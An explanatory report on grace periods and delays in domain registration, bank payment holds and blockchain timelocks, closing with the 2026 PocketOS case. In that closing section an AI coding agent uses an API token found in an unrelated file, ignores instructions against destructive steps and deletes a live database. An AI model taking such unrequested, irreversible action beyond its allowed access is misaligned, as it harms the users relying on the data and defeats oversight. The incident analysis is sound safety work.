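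Other registries set different periods. Australia's .au has a three-day add period and a 24-hour pending-delete period, according to Identity Digital's *Server Status Codes are Set by Your Domain's Registry*.

A new domain name can be used at once, so the add grace period delays only when the payment becomes final. A name cancelled during this period gets no redemption period, so if a registrar cancels the wrong one, anyone can register it immediately.

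### What happens to an expired name

Suppose a bakery's .com name expires on 1 October 2026 because the card on file has run out. Its registrar waits 30 days before deleting expired names. Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, events would go roughly like this:

| Date | What happens | What the bakery can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late September | The registrar sends two reminders | Renew |
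| 1 October | The registration expires | Renew |
| By 6 October | The registrar sends a third notice | Renew |
| By 23 October | The registrar stops the name from working | Renew, and the name soon works again |
| 31 October | The registrar deletes the name, and the registry keeps it switched off | Have it restored for a fee |
| 30 November | The redemption period ends | Nothing |
| 5 December | The registry purges the name | Register it again, if nobody else has |

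The 65 days between expiry and release match the timeline in No-IP's *My Domain is in the Redemption Period, What is This?*, but the first 30 days are not guaranteed. Registrars may delete a name at any time after it expires. If the bakery's registrar did so on 3 October, it would have to switch the name off from 1 October, and the bakery would lose it four weeks sooner.

The outage is a deliberate warning, like the outage AWS causes by disabling a key before destroying it. ICANN (2013) explains that registrars must interrupt the name's service before deleting the name, to help the owner notice that it has expired. The bakery may have ignored three emails, but its customers will probably complain when the website disappears. If the registrar shows visitors its own page instead, it must state there that the name has expired and explain how to renew it.

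In this example, the bakery has at least 38 days of outage to save the name, eight before the deletion and 30 after. That is plenty for a shop that takes orders online, but it may not be enough for the website of an annual conference or for a company's former name that now receives only occasional email.

The outage can also block the registrar's notices if the bakery gave the registrar an email address at the expired name. ICANN recommends that registrars ask customers for a second email address that doesn't depend on the name.

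The longer the bakery waits, the more it is likely to pay. Registrars set their own restoration fees, and MainReg's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP)* lists one of $150, possibly plus the normal renewal fee. After the bakery pays, the registrar still has to send the registry a report with supporting information to complete the restoration, usually within seven days, according to ICANN's *EPP Status Codes*. If the report doesn't arrive, the name goes back into the redemption period, so the bakery should check its status after paying.

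A deleted name has the status `pendingDelete` during the redemption period, a restoration and the last five days. Only a second status shows which of these applies. A person or program that checks only for `pendingDelete` could treat a name as lost when the registrar can still restore it.

The commit point comes when the redemption period ends, five days before the purge. In Hollenbeck's diagram of the process, the only way out of the final state is the purge. The former owner can try to register the name again after the purge, but has no priority over anyone else.

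### Domain tasting

According to *GNSO Issues Report on Domain Tasting* (Farrell, Lentz and Jones, 2007), registries introduced the five-day refund for new names with the agreement of registrars, not through ICANN's policy process. Chuck Gomes of VeriSign, which runs .com, recalled that customers sometimes mistyped a name and the registrar had no way to recover the fee it had paid the registry. The refund became part of the .com contract in 2001. NCUC (2007), ICANN's group for non-commercial users, suggested that the rule may have been based on the assumption that nobody could make commercial use of a name in less than five days.

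Online advertising made such short uses profitable. Domain tasting worked like this:

1. A program registered names in bulk, including misspellings of well-known brands.
2. Each name led to a page of adverts, which earned money when a visitor clicked on one.
3. The company measured each name's traffic and income for up to five days.
4. It kept the names that seemed likely to earn more than the annual fee, about $6, and cancelled the rest for a full refund.

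Deletions began to rise in early 2005. In January 2007, ten registrars made 45,450,897 of the 47,824,131 deletions in .com and .net, or 95%. In .org, five registrars cancelled 1,773,910 new names that month and kept 10,862. Few companies were responsible for these deletions. Rodenbaugh, Nordling and Jones (2007), in *GNSO Outcomes Report on Domain Tasting*, found that the three registrars with the most cancellations in .com in April 2007 shared an address and phone number in Miami.

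Tasting made names unavailable to other people, often only for a few days, so names seemed to appear and disappear. ICANN's business users claimed that tasting tied up tens of millions of names at any time. That looks too high, because even if every name deleted in January 2007 had been held for the full five days, about 7.7 million would have been tied up at any moment.

Trademark owners had a stronger complaint, because by the time they had prepared a case against someone using a misspelling of their brand, the name had often been cancelled, and sometimes another company had registered it. Many people also suspected that tasting helped criminals who set up fake bank websites. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, investigated and concluded that these criminals did not use tasting, although the group's members did have many more new names to monitor.

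### Abolish the refund or limit it

In a survey by Rodenbaugh and colleagues, 110 of 173 respondents wanted to abolish the refund period. Only 17 of 181 had ever asked to cancel a registration during that period. Most respondents were trademark owners or their representatives, the people most harmed by domain tasting, so the results reflect their views rather than those of domain owners in general.

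Registrars used the refund for more than correcting typing errors. They cancelled names bought with a stolen card, and tested their systems by registering and deleting a name. Some reserved a name while a customer finished paying. One registrar, which sold names for over $100 each, let customers cancel if they changed their minds.

The .org registry had already tried charging for cancellations. From 26 May 2007, registrars that cancelled more than 90% of their new names paid five cents for each cancelled name. Cancellations fell from 2.4 million in May to 152,700 in June. A representative of the registry said that two companies had done most of the domain tasting in .org and both had stopped because of the charge.

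*GNSO Final Report on Domain Tasting* (Gasster, 2008) records the compromise that followed. Many supporters of a limit on refunds would have preferred to abolish them, but accepted that registrars found them valuable. Registries and registrars also pointed out that abolition wouldn't end tasting, since a company could still try out names at full price.

ICANN gave each registrar a monthly allowance of free cancellations for each domain ending:

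```
free cancellations = 50, or 10% of net new registrations, whichever is greater
```

Net new registrations are those left after cancellations. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the example of a registrar that registers 1,000 names and cancels 300, leaving 700 net new registrations. The registrar gets 70 free cancellations and pays for the other 230. From July 2008 ICANN charged 20 cents for each of those 230, or $46 in total. From April 2009 registries had to keep the whole registration fee. At .org's price of $6.75, the 230 cancellations would cost $1,552.50.

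The number of cancellations fell each time the price rose:

| | June 2008 | July 2008 | April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each cancellation above the allowance | Nothing | $0.20 | $6.75 or more |
| Cancellations in .com | 15,738,292 | 2,483,953 | 37,519 |
| Cancellations in .net | 1,860,164 | 249,958 | 6,202 |
| Cancellations in all endings that reported them | 17,668,750 | 2,785,605 | 58,218 |

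The total fell by 84% in the first month and by 99.7% overall. ICANN (2011) attributes the whole fall to the April 2009 policy, but its figures show that most of it came with the 20-cent charge. Tasting had probably already declined before the charge, since ten registrars alone deleted 45 million names in January 2007. Even so, the sudden fall in July 2008, a year after a similar one in .org, is strong evidence that the charges worked.

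Some tasting continued under the smaller charge, until the loss of the full fee ended nearly all of it. Domain Name Wire's *Domain name tasting down 84* (2008) reports that 2.6 million of July's cancellations exceeded the allowance. At 20 cents each, they would have cost registrars about $520,000. Some companies may still have found tasting profitable at that price, and others may have been slow to stop.

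### Why such a small charge was enough

Tasters cancelled almost everything they registered, so even a tiny fee per cancellation added up for each name they kept. One submission to Rodenbaugh and colleagues counted 587 million deletions by ten registrars over two years, in which their holdings grew by 2.7 million names. That is about 217 deletions for each name gained. A fee of 20 cents per deletion would add about $43 to the cost of a name that normally cost $6 a year, and a fee of $6.75 would add almost $1,500.

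Someone who mistypes a name, by contrast, cancels once. The .uk registry, which allows deletions only to correct mistakes, introduced a monthly limit in 2006 of five names or 5% of registrations, whichever was greater. Deletions then fell from 2% of registrations to 0.37%. If the rate of honest mistakes is close to that, ICANN's 10% allowance covers them many times over. Companies that registered names only to taste them cancelled more than 99%, so ICANN didn't need a precise limit to separate them from people correcting mistakes.

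The refund rule worked when people cancelled only after noticing a mistake and contacting a registrar. Once programs could register and cancel millions of names, it amounted to a free five-day trial of any unregistered name. The same problem can arise wherever a cancellable action reserves something that other people want. For example, an AI agent causes it on a small scale when it books refundable hotel rooms in five cities while its user decides where to go.

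But tasting is a poor reason to abolish free cancellation. ICANN kept the five-day period, so registrars can still correct ordinary mistakes at no cost. They can also ask for an exemption from the limit in extraordinary circumstances, though few have needed one. ICANN's policy council reviewed the results in 2010 and saw no reason to change the limit. The .us registry has the same limit, according to Registry Services' *AGP (Add Grace Period) Limits Policy* (2021).

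One weakness of the limit is that it applies to registrars rather than to their customers. A registrar with 100,000 net new registrations a month can cancel 10,000 names for free, and one customer with a program could use up the whole allowance. The registrar would then have to pay for other customers' mistaken registrations, so it has a good reason to set its own limits. Splitting the business among many registrars, as some tasters did, gains little, because a hundred small registrars would together have only 5,000 free cancellations a month for each domain ending.

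ICANN is in the early stages of work on a rule that would apply sooner, when names are registered. According to *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs* (Murphy, 2026), the rule would stop new or untrusted customers from registering names in bulk until they have shown that they are trustworthy. It is aimed at spam and malicious software rather than tasting, but Murphy expects it to affect AI agents that register names. ICANN could not approve such a rule before the end of 2027.

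## Holds on payments and blockchain votes

A registry can restore a deleted domain name because nobody else has received it yet. An instant bank transfer reaches the recipient within seconds, and the recipient can immediately send the money to another account. A delay therefore has to come before the bank releases the payment.

### Why sent money is hard to recover

Many victims of payment fraud send the money themselves. A caller posing as a police officer, for example, may persuade someone to move their savings to a "safe" account. Regulators call this authorised push payment fraud. Passwords and confirmation codes do little to stop it, because the account's real owner enters them.

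Gan Kim Yong, who chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, reports in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that victims made or authorised the transfer in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025. Banks try to recall the money when a customer reports a fraud, but by then the scammers may have moved it through many accounts.

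Reported payment fraud in India rose from 260,000 cases worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to 2.8 million cases worth ₹229 billion in 2025, according to *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The paper notes that payments to merchants usually come with a dispute procedure, while transfers between bank accounts have nothing comparable.

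### The UK's power to delay suspicious payments

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had up to four business days to investigate a payment they suspect results from fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, sets out the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A firm needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone other than the payer has been dishonest, based on facts and not just speculation. An unusual payment may justify further questions, but many customers have good reasons for making one.

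Suppose a customer orders a payment on Thursday 3 December 2026. The bank has until the end of Friday to establish its grounds for suspicion, and until the end of Wednesday 9 December to pay or refuse. Because of the weekend, the customer could wait six days.

The bank may use this time only to contact the payer, the police or the other firms involved and decide what to do. If it finds the payment is genuine, it must send the money at once. It must also tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the payer of taking part in the fraud or the law forbids telling them. The money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it.

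The FCA says the law does not require firms to delay payments. But firms have a reason to do so, because a separate rule requiring them to reimburse victims of this type of fraud took effect three weeks before the new power.

Some firms asked the FCA whether they could also use the delay to talk the customer out of paying, and the FCA confirmed that the rules allow this. If the bank just refuses the payment, a victim who trusts the scammer may send the money through another bank. Persuading the customer is probably the most valuable use of the four days, since the victim usually knows more than the bank about the supposed investment or relative in trouble but hasn't yet looked at it sceptically.

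### Singapore's 24-hour hold

Singapore's seven largest retail banks limit how quickly money can leave personal accounts with at least S$50,000, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If a digital payment would bring the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half its balance, the bank holds the payment for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with every later payment from the account.

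For example, a customer with S$80,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send another S$15,000 in the afternoon. The second payment takes the total past S$40,000, half the balance, so the bank holds it. The customer then has 24 hours to cancel it before the bank sends it. The first S$30,000 has already gone. A scammer who knows the rule could also avoid the hold by asking for slightly less than half the balance, though the banks have other checks that might catch such a payment.

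Customers can't approve a payee in advance to avoid the hold. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) says this is for their own safety. Customers also can't opt out, according to *Safety and Security*, a page by OCBC, one of the banks. To make an urgent payment, they have to verify it with the bank at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. Regular payments and bills to recognised organisations are exempt.

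### India's abandoned one-hour delay

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed a simpler rule. Banks would hold most transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more for an hour, whether or not they looked suspicious, and the payer could cancel for any reason during that time. Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so exempting smaller payments would give up little protection.

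The proposal had a large bypass, since a payer could exempt an urgent transfer or all transfers to a particular person. RBI itself acknowledged the weakness that a fraudster who can talk someone into making a payment can also talk them into exempting it. Singapore's rule is rightly stricter on this point.

RBI dropped the delay from the draft rules it published on 23 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The draft instead lets customers choose a "trusted person" who must approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. If this person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). This reverses the April default, under which the transfer went through when the time ran out.

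This is a better safeguard for a customer who believes a scammer's story, because the trusted person probably hasn't heard the story and isn't under the same pressure. But the customer has to sign up, and the safeguard doesn't cover transfers through UPI, the payment system behind many of India's phone payment apps. RBI's April version would have applied by default to people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities. Opting out would have taken 24 hours.

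| Rule | Payments it covers | Longest delay | If nobody acts | How to avoid the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | Those the bank has reason to suspect | End of the fourth business day | The bank must decide whether to pay | The bank can choose not to use it |
| Singapore, since October 2025 | Those that take more than half the money from a large account within 24 hours | 24 hours | The bank pays | Verify the payment with the bank |
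| India, proposed in April 2026 and dropped | Most transfers of ₹10,000 or more | 1 hour | The bank pays | Exempt the transfer or the payee |
| India, draft of November 2026 | Transfers above the customer's own limit | 1 hour | The bank cancels | Don't sign up, or pay through UPI |

### The cost to honest payers

There is little evidence yet of how much fraud these holds prevent. Singapore's banks reported that their security measures averted S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025, but that total covers all their measures and predates the 24-hour hold. Scam cases had also fallen by 26% before the hold began. In the UK, the FCA planned to collect data from firms but gave no results in its guidance.

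The drawbacks are easier to see. Gan acknowledges that many of the payments banks flag are legitimate, and that the hold has inconvenienced customers. Two people complained in letters to The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, and one wanted the banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts. The reply, *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* (Ong-Ang and Chew, 2025), explains that some scams move money between the victim's own accounts first. A bank also can't check who owns an account at another bank.

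A late payment can make a customer miss a share purchase or incur a credit card penalty. Singapore's banks advise customers to plan urgent payments in advance. UK banks must cover interest and charges that result directly from a delay, even if they refuse the payment, but they don't have to compensate customers for missed investments. The UK approach seems fairer, and it gives banks a reason not to hold payments carelessly.

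Delays can also confuse the recipient. Some respondents told the FCA that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, and then receive the money days later.

### How a timelock works

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. These programs hold users' money and move it according to their code, with no bank that could delay a payment. A service's token holders often vote on changes to the code, and a malicious change could send all the money to one person.

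A timelock is code that makes an approved change wait for a fixed time before it runs. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a widely copied version. Its three main commands work roughly like this:

```
queue     Store the change and the earliest time it may run.
          Reject it if that time is sooner than now + delay.

cancel    Remove the change from the queue.

execute   Run the change if it is still in the queue, its time has come,
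          and no more than 14 days have passed since then.
```

The timelock accepts these commands only from Compound's voting program. The code allows a delay of 2 to 30 days, and Compound chose 2. Any change to the delay must also go through the timelock, so a majority can't vote to remove the delay and take the money the same day.

Once the delay ends, a change runs only when someone sends the `execute` command. Anyone may send it, but if nobody does within 14 days, the change lapses. In Compound's code, these 14 days are named the "grace period", although the mandatory wait is already over.

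In 2021 the whole process took about a week, with two days before voting began, three days of voting and two days in the timelock. During the last two days, users could read a change that was certain to become executable and withdraw their money if they disliked it. The proposer could cancel the change, but anyone else could do so only if the proposer no longer had enough votes to make a proposal.

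In July 2024 the wait gave Compound's users time to negotiate. A group led by a large investor known as Humpy narrowly won a vote to move 499,000 COMP, Compound's own token, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had created. Opponents considered this an attack on the service, and before the change took effect the two sides reached a deal under which the group cancelled it. The delay prevented the transfer only because the people with the power to cancel it agreed to do so.

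### The Beanstalk theft

Beanstalk, another service on Ethereum, issued a digital currency meant to stay close to one dollar. It had an ordinary voting process and an emergency one. Under the emergency process, a proposal had to wait at least a day, after which anyone could put it into effect immediately if two-thirds of all votes supported it.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer Beanstalk's funds to them, along with another that offered a donation to Ukraine. The waiting period passed and nobody stopped the malicious proposal. On 17 April the attacker did the following in a single transaction:

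1. They borrowed about $1 billion in digital currencies through flash loans, which need no security because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction.
2. They deposited the money in Beanstalk, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes.
3. They voted for the proposal and used the emergency route to carry it out.
4. They withdrew the deposits and the stolen funds, repaid the loans and kept the rest.

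Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept somewhat less than $80 million of it and sent $250,000 to a Ukrainian donation fund.

The one-day wait came before the vote, when the proposal had little visible support and probably looked harmless to anyone who didn't read its code. The attacker then won the vote and immediately took the money. Ordinary users couldn't have prevented this by voting against the proposal, because the loans gave the attacker a large enough majority to outvote them.

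Compound's design would have blocked this attack. It counts the tokens people held at an earlier point, so tokens borrowed for a single transaction carry no votes. Its timelock also starts after the vote, when everyone can see that a change has passed. Moving Beanstalk's one-day wait to after the vote would alone have defeated the flash loans, since the attacker could not have kept the borrowed money overnight.

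Even a well-placed delay is useful only if people can see what will run. In May 2023 an attacker took control of the voting system of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of digital money, by replacing a proposal's code after voters had approved it. Even a careful reading of the original code would not have shown voters what would run.

### The Compound bug

Compound's own timelock caused trouble in September 2021. The service rewarded its users with COMP tokens, and its voters had approved an update to how it distributed them. The new code used "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to". Nobody caught the error during the full week of waiting and voting, and when the update took effect at the end of the month, some users could claim far more COMP than Compound owed them.

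People noticed within hours. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that nobody had the means to switch off the distribution, and that any change had to go through the seven-day process. The events then unfolded like this:

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–30 September | The faulty update took effect, putting up to about 280,000 COMP at risk, worth more than $80 million |
| 3 October | Someone triggered a routine transfer of about 202,000 more COMP into the faulty program |
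| About 7 October | The earliest date on which a repair could take effect |

The transfer on 3 October came from a separate store of tokens that topped up the rewards program. Anyone could trigger it, but nobody had done so for about two months, so a large amount had built up. The transfer brought the total at risk to nearly half a million COMP, and users claimed much of this too while the repair was still pending.

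The bug affected only reward tokens, not users' deposits. Leshner asked people to return what they had wrongly received, and some did, but Compound couldn't force the others to.

The seven-day process included no way to distinguish a repair from an attack. This makes some sense, because a thief could easily describe a malicious change as an urgent repair. But it meant that a mistake people had discovered within hours kept costing money for at least a week. A similar but less expensive delay happened in August 2022, when an approved update to Compound's price data broke its market for ether, Ethereum's currency. Users again had to wait about a week for the correction.

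### A separate power to pause

Beanstalk's delay failed because nobody both recognised the proposal as malicious and stopped it. At Compound, many people were watching, but the delay also held up their repair. A longer delay might have helped Beanstalk, but it would have made Compound's problem worse.

The usual answer is to keep the delay for changes and give a small group the power to pause the service immediately. Compound had such a group in 2021, called the pause guardian. It could stop new deposits, new loans, transfers of deposits, and the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, but its powers didn't cover reward payments. If it could have stopped those too, the loss would probably have been a small fraction of what it was, and voters could have taken a week over the repair without further harm.

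A pause could not have stopped the Beanstalk attack once it began, because everything happened in one transaction. The group would have had to act during the previous day, which would have required someone to read the proposal's code.

Users have to trust whoever holds this power. The group could freeze the service by mistake, under pressure from a government, or because a thief had stolen its passwords. It could also fail to act when needed. Compound limited the possible damage by giving the guardian no power to take anyone's money or to stop users from withdrawing deposits and repaying loans. Only the voters could lift a pause, so undoing a mistaken one took as long as any other change.

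Some services give an emergency group much more power. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a Security Council that can replace the network's code without the usual delay if nine of its twelve members agree. This lets the council repair a fault as well as stop the losses, but nine dishonest members could also steal from users. Beanstalk's emergency route was riskier because it gave similar power to anyone who could gather enough votes for a few seconds. When a pause is enough to contain the damage, it is safer to allow only a pause and leave the repair to the slower process.

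Bank customers can have a similar power over their own accounts. Singapore's banks already offer a "kill switch", and India's draft rules would require every bank to provide a "Stop Switch" from 1 July 2027. According to MK, in *RBI draft*, the switch would immediately block all new payments by the customer, but not incoming money, existing regular payments or loan instalments. Turning it off would require security checks at least as strong as those for turning it on. This requires less trust than a blockchain's guardian does, because customers can freeze only their own accounts. But without the one-hour hold that RBI dropped, a customer who realises two minutes after a transfer that the caller was a fraudster can use the switch only to block further payments, not to cancel that transfer.

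## The AI agent that deleted PocketOS's database in 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental businesses. Railway, the company hosting the database, gave customers 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a storage volume, but only if the volume was deleted on Railway's website. The agent sent its command through the API, so the grace period did not apply.

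### How Railway's 48-hour window worked

Railway first offered the grace period for whole projects and later extended it to volumes. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains what happens when a customer deletes a volume on the website, which Railway calls the dashboard:

1. The customer adds the deletion to a list of pending changes and then deploys the list. Railway checks that the customer is an administrator and, if they have set up two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
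2. A program marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
3. The program emails the administrators to tell them about the deletion.
4. It waits until someone cancels or the 48 hours run out.
5. If someone cancels, the program removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the volume, including the data on the disk.

Railway runs the countdown in Temporal, a system that records each step of a long job and can resume it after a crash. If an error interrupts the countdown, the program removes the deletion mark and reports the error, so the customer keeps the data.

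Before the countdown starts, another piece of code checks whether to delay the deletion at all. In plain language, the version that Railway published works like this:

```
if the request doesn't ask for a delay,
or the user or the change ID is missing:
    destroy the volume now
otherwise:
    start the 48-hour countdown
```

The change ID identifies the list of changes that the customer deployed, so a request from elsewhere may not have one. According to Abdelwahab, this rule lets the same code handle both direct cleanup and delayed deletion. It also means that a request without the ID destroys the data immediately. At Google Cloud, a blank field similarly led to the scheduled deletion of UniSuper's systems. It would be safer to start the countdown whenever information is missing, and to destroy a volume at once only when the request explicitly specifies immediate deletion.

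### The same mistake eleven days earlier

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* accurately warned that the API's `volumeDelete` command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", but didn't mention that the dashboard worked differently. A customer who had once restored a volume in the dashboard could easily have assumed that the API offered the same protection.

On 13 April 2026 a customer lost a live database this way. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one with `volumeDelete`, but that volume held the live data. They asked Railway whether any internal snapshot or backup had survived.

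A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The 48-hour window covered only the dashboard, and the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". Railway therefore knew about the bypass, but the employee treated it as documented behaviour rather than a fault.

Nothing in the customer's post suggests that an AI agent was involved. Someone fixing a configuration problem confused two similar volumes and sent one command. Atlassian's engineers had run their script in a mode meant for permanent deletion, whereas Railway's customer lost the grace period just by using a different interface.

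Railway kept the API immediate because scripts that test and release software relied on a command taking effect when they called it. A script might delete a test database and then create another with the same name, which a pending deletion can prevent. In *Cannot restore my volume*, injung reports deleting a volume called `cache-volume` and being unable to reuse the name because Railway still considered it occupied.

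But such scripts could have requested immediate deletion, as they can in AWS Secrets Manager. Deleting immediately by default saved the owners of test databases a little trouble, but put other customers at risk of losing live databases.

### One command on 24 April

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports for ABC News on a post by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, about the accident. Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.

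To do this, the agent used an API token, a string of characters that works as a digital key. It found the token in a file unrelated to its task, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` command. According to Crane, deleting the database took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. That explanation may not be reliable, but the guess would have been easy to make. On Railway, one volume can have a separate "instance" in each environment, and the agent's command gave the volume's ID without naming an environment.

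The agent also had written instructions not to take destructive steps that the user hadn't asked for. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses PocketOS to illustrate the difference between stating a boundary and enforcing it. It argues that an instruction does not count as a control if the agent's tools and credentials still let it do what the instruction forbids. An insurer would have found no control that prevented the agent from deleting live data.

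In the dashboard, the agent would have faced four safeguards: the list of pending changes, the administrator check, two-factor authentication if Crane had set it up, and the 48-hour wait. It avoided all of them by using the token to call the API. It probably didn't do this to escape the safeguards, since programming agents normally do such work through APIs.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes. But the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, some of the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

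### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway gave its own account in a blog post four days after the deletion, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides agree that the agent used a token it had found and that Railway's API carried out the command without asking for confirmation. They disagree about other points:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token can do everything, in every environment | Railway offers narrower tokens, but this one had the broadest access |
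| The backups | They were in the volume and disappeared with it | They only looked unavailable on the dashboard |
| What was mainly to blame | The design of Railway's service, more than the agent | A "rogue customer AI" with full permissions, using an old part of the API |

Each side is partly right about the token. Crane says he created it to add and remove domain names and did not know it could delete a volume. Railway's *Public API* describes an account token, which can do anything its owner can, and tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment of a project. So Crane was wrong that nobody could limit a token to one environment.

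However, these three kinds of token all allow the same actions and differ only in where they work. Railway offers finer permissions for outside apps that a customer connects to their account, but the ordinary choices did not include a token that could manage only domain names. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's website did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest one gave the token more access than the work required.

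Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* repeats his quotation from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, `volumeDelete` also deleted the backups' entries in Railway's records, so the dashboard no longer showed them. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case of events such as a fire or a hardware failure.

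Railway's version fits the outcome better, because the data was recovered. But a backup that only Railway's staff can find is little immediate help to a customer with people waiting at the rental desk. Railway still warns in its guide to database backups that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume itself. It recommends logical dumps for that, which are exported copies of a database's contents that the customer can store elsewhere.

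Cooper called `volumeDelete` a "legacy endpoint", which is accurate but leaves out that the command was in Railway's current documentation and that Railway's staff had explained its behaviour to antjanlaban.

### Recovery

Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, and Crane confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. Since the restoration was quick, most of the delay seems to have come from reaching someone who could find the backups.

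By then PocketOS was running on its three-month-old backup. The recovered database therefore lacked anything the rental companies had entered or reconstructed over the weekend, and someone would have had to merge the two databases. Cancelling a pending deletion within minutes would have avoided most of this work.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare PocketOS with the DataTalks.Club deletion and a similar accident in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. They rightly point out that in all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent and the data survived in a layer that the agent couldn't reach. In two of the cases, however, the customer hadn't known about the surviving copy and couldn't restore it without help.

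Other Railway customers shouldn't count on the same rescue, only on the 48-hour recovery window. antjanlaban had asked for this kind of internal backup and was told that the data were permanently gone. In May 2026, an employee told another customer that a live project couldn't be recovered because its 48 hours had expired, according to *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*. The employee added that Railway kept no snapshots beyond that point. Railway may keep its disaster backups only briefly after a deletion, or support staff may not normally search them.

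### What Railway changed

By 28 April Railway had given `volumeDelete` the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, and it also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Railway announced the change to customers in *Changelog #0288* on 1 May and acknowledged that the command had previously removed volumes "with no recovery path". Railway already had the countdown, the email and the restoration procedure, which is probably why it could extend them to the API within four days. It could presumably have done so just as quickly after the mistake on 13 April.

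Railway also encourages customers to connect their agents through its remote server for MCP, a standard way for AI tools to use outside services. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token instead of one that stays on disk. This limits the agent's access, which a delay doesn't do. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the customer has given it access to that project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

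At least one way to destroy data without the delay seems to have survived the change. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" now had the delay, but Railway distinguishes between deleting a volume and wiping it, which erases the contents and leaves the empty volume in place. On 7 May, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after replacing a database's volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour window applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if they had wiped it. Railway's *Backups* says that wiping a volume also deletes all its backups. An agent that wiped a volume to "reset" a database could therefore still destroy the data immediately.

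### Pending deletions that customers couldn't see

Customers' posts on Railway's support forum over the following months reveal some weaknesses in the window's design. They can't show how often restoration fails, because people who restore a volume without difficulty have no reason to post.

Several customers had trouble telling that a deletion was pending. In August 2026 meirelon reported, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, that Railway's command-line tool printed "deleted" while the volume stayed in the list. The customer assumed the command had failed and tried again in other ways, but the first attempt had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour grace period. The dashboard didn't show the volume because it no longer belonged to any service, so only an email indicated that the deletion was pending. meirelon suggested the message "queued for deletion — retained for 48h".

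alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, describes six attempts to remove a leftover volume called `postgres-volume-R-MM`. The same project held a live volume called `postgres-volume`. Every further attempt was another chance to pick the wrong one, and an AI agent that gets the same misleading message could make the attempts much faster. An API that delays a deletion should therefore return a status such as "pending" with the date of destruction, and not just report success.

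Railway told alfer-svg that nobody, including its own staff, could shorten the wait. The simplified code that Railway had published was less strict, since a signal other than "cancel" would end the wait early and destroy the volume. The rule annoys people who are tidying up, but it prevents an agent from persuading a support employee to skip the delay.

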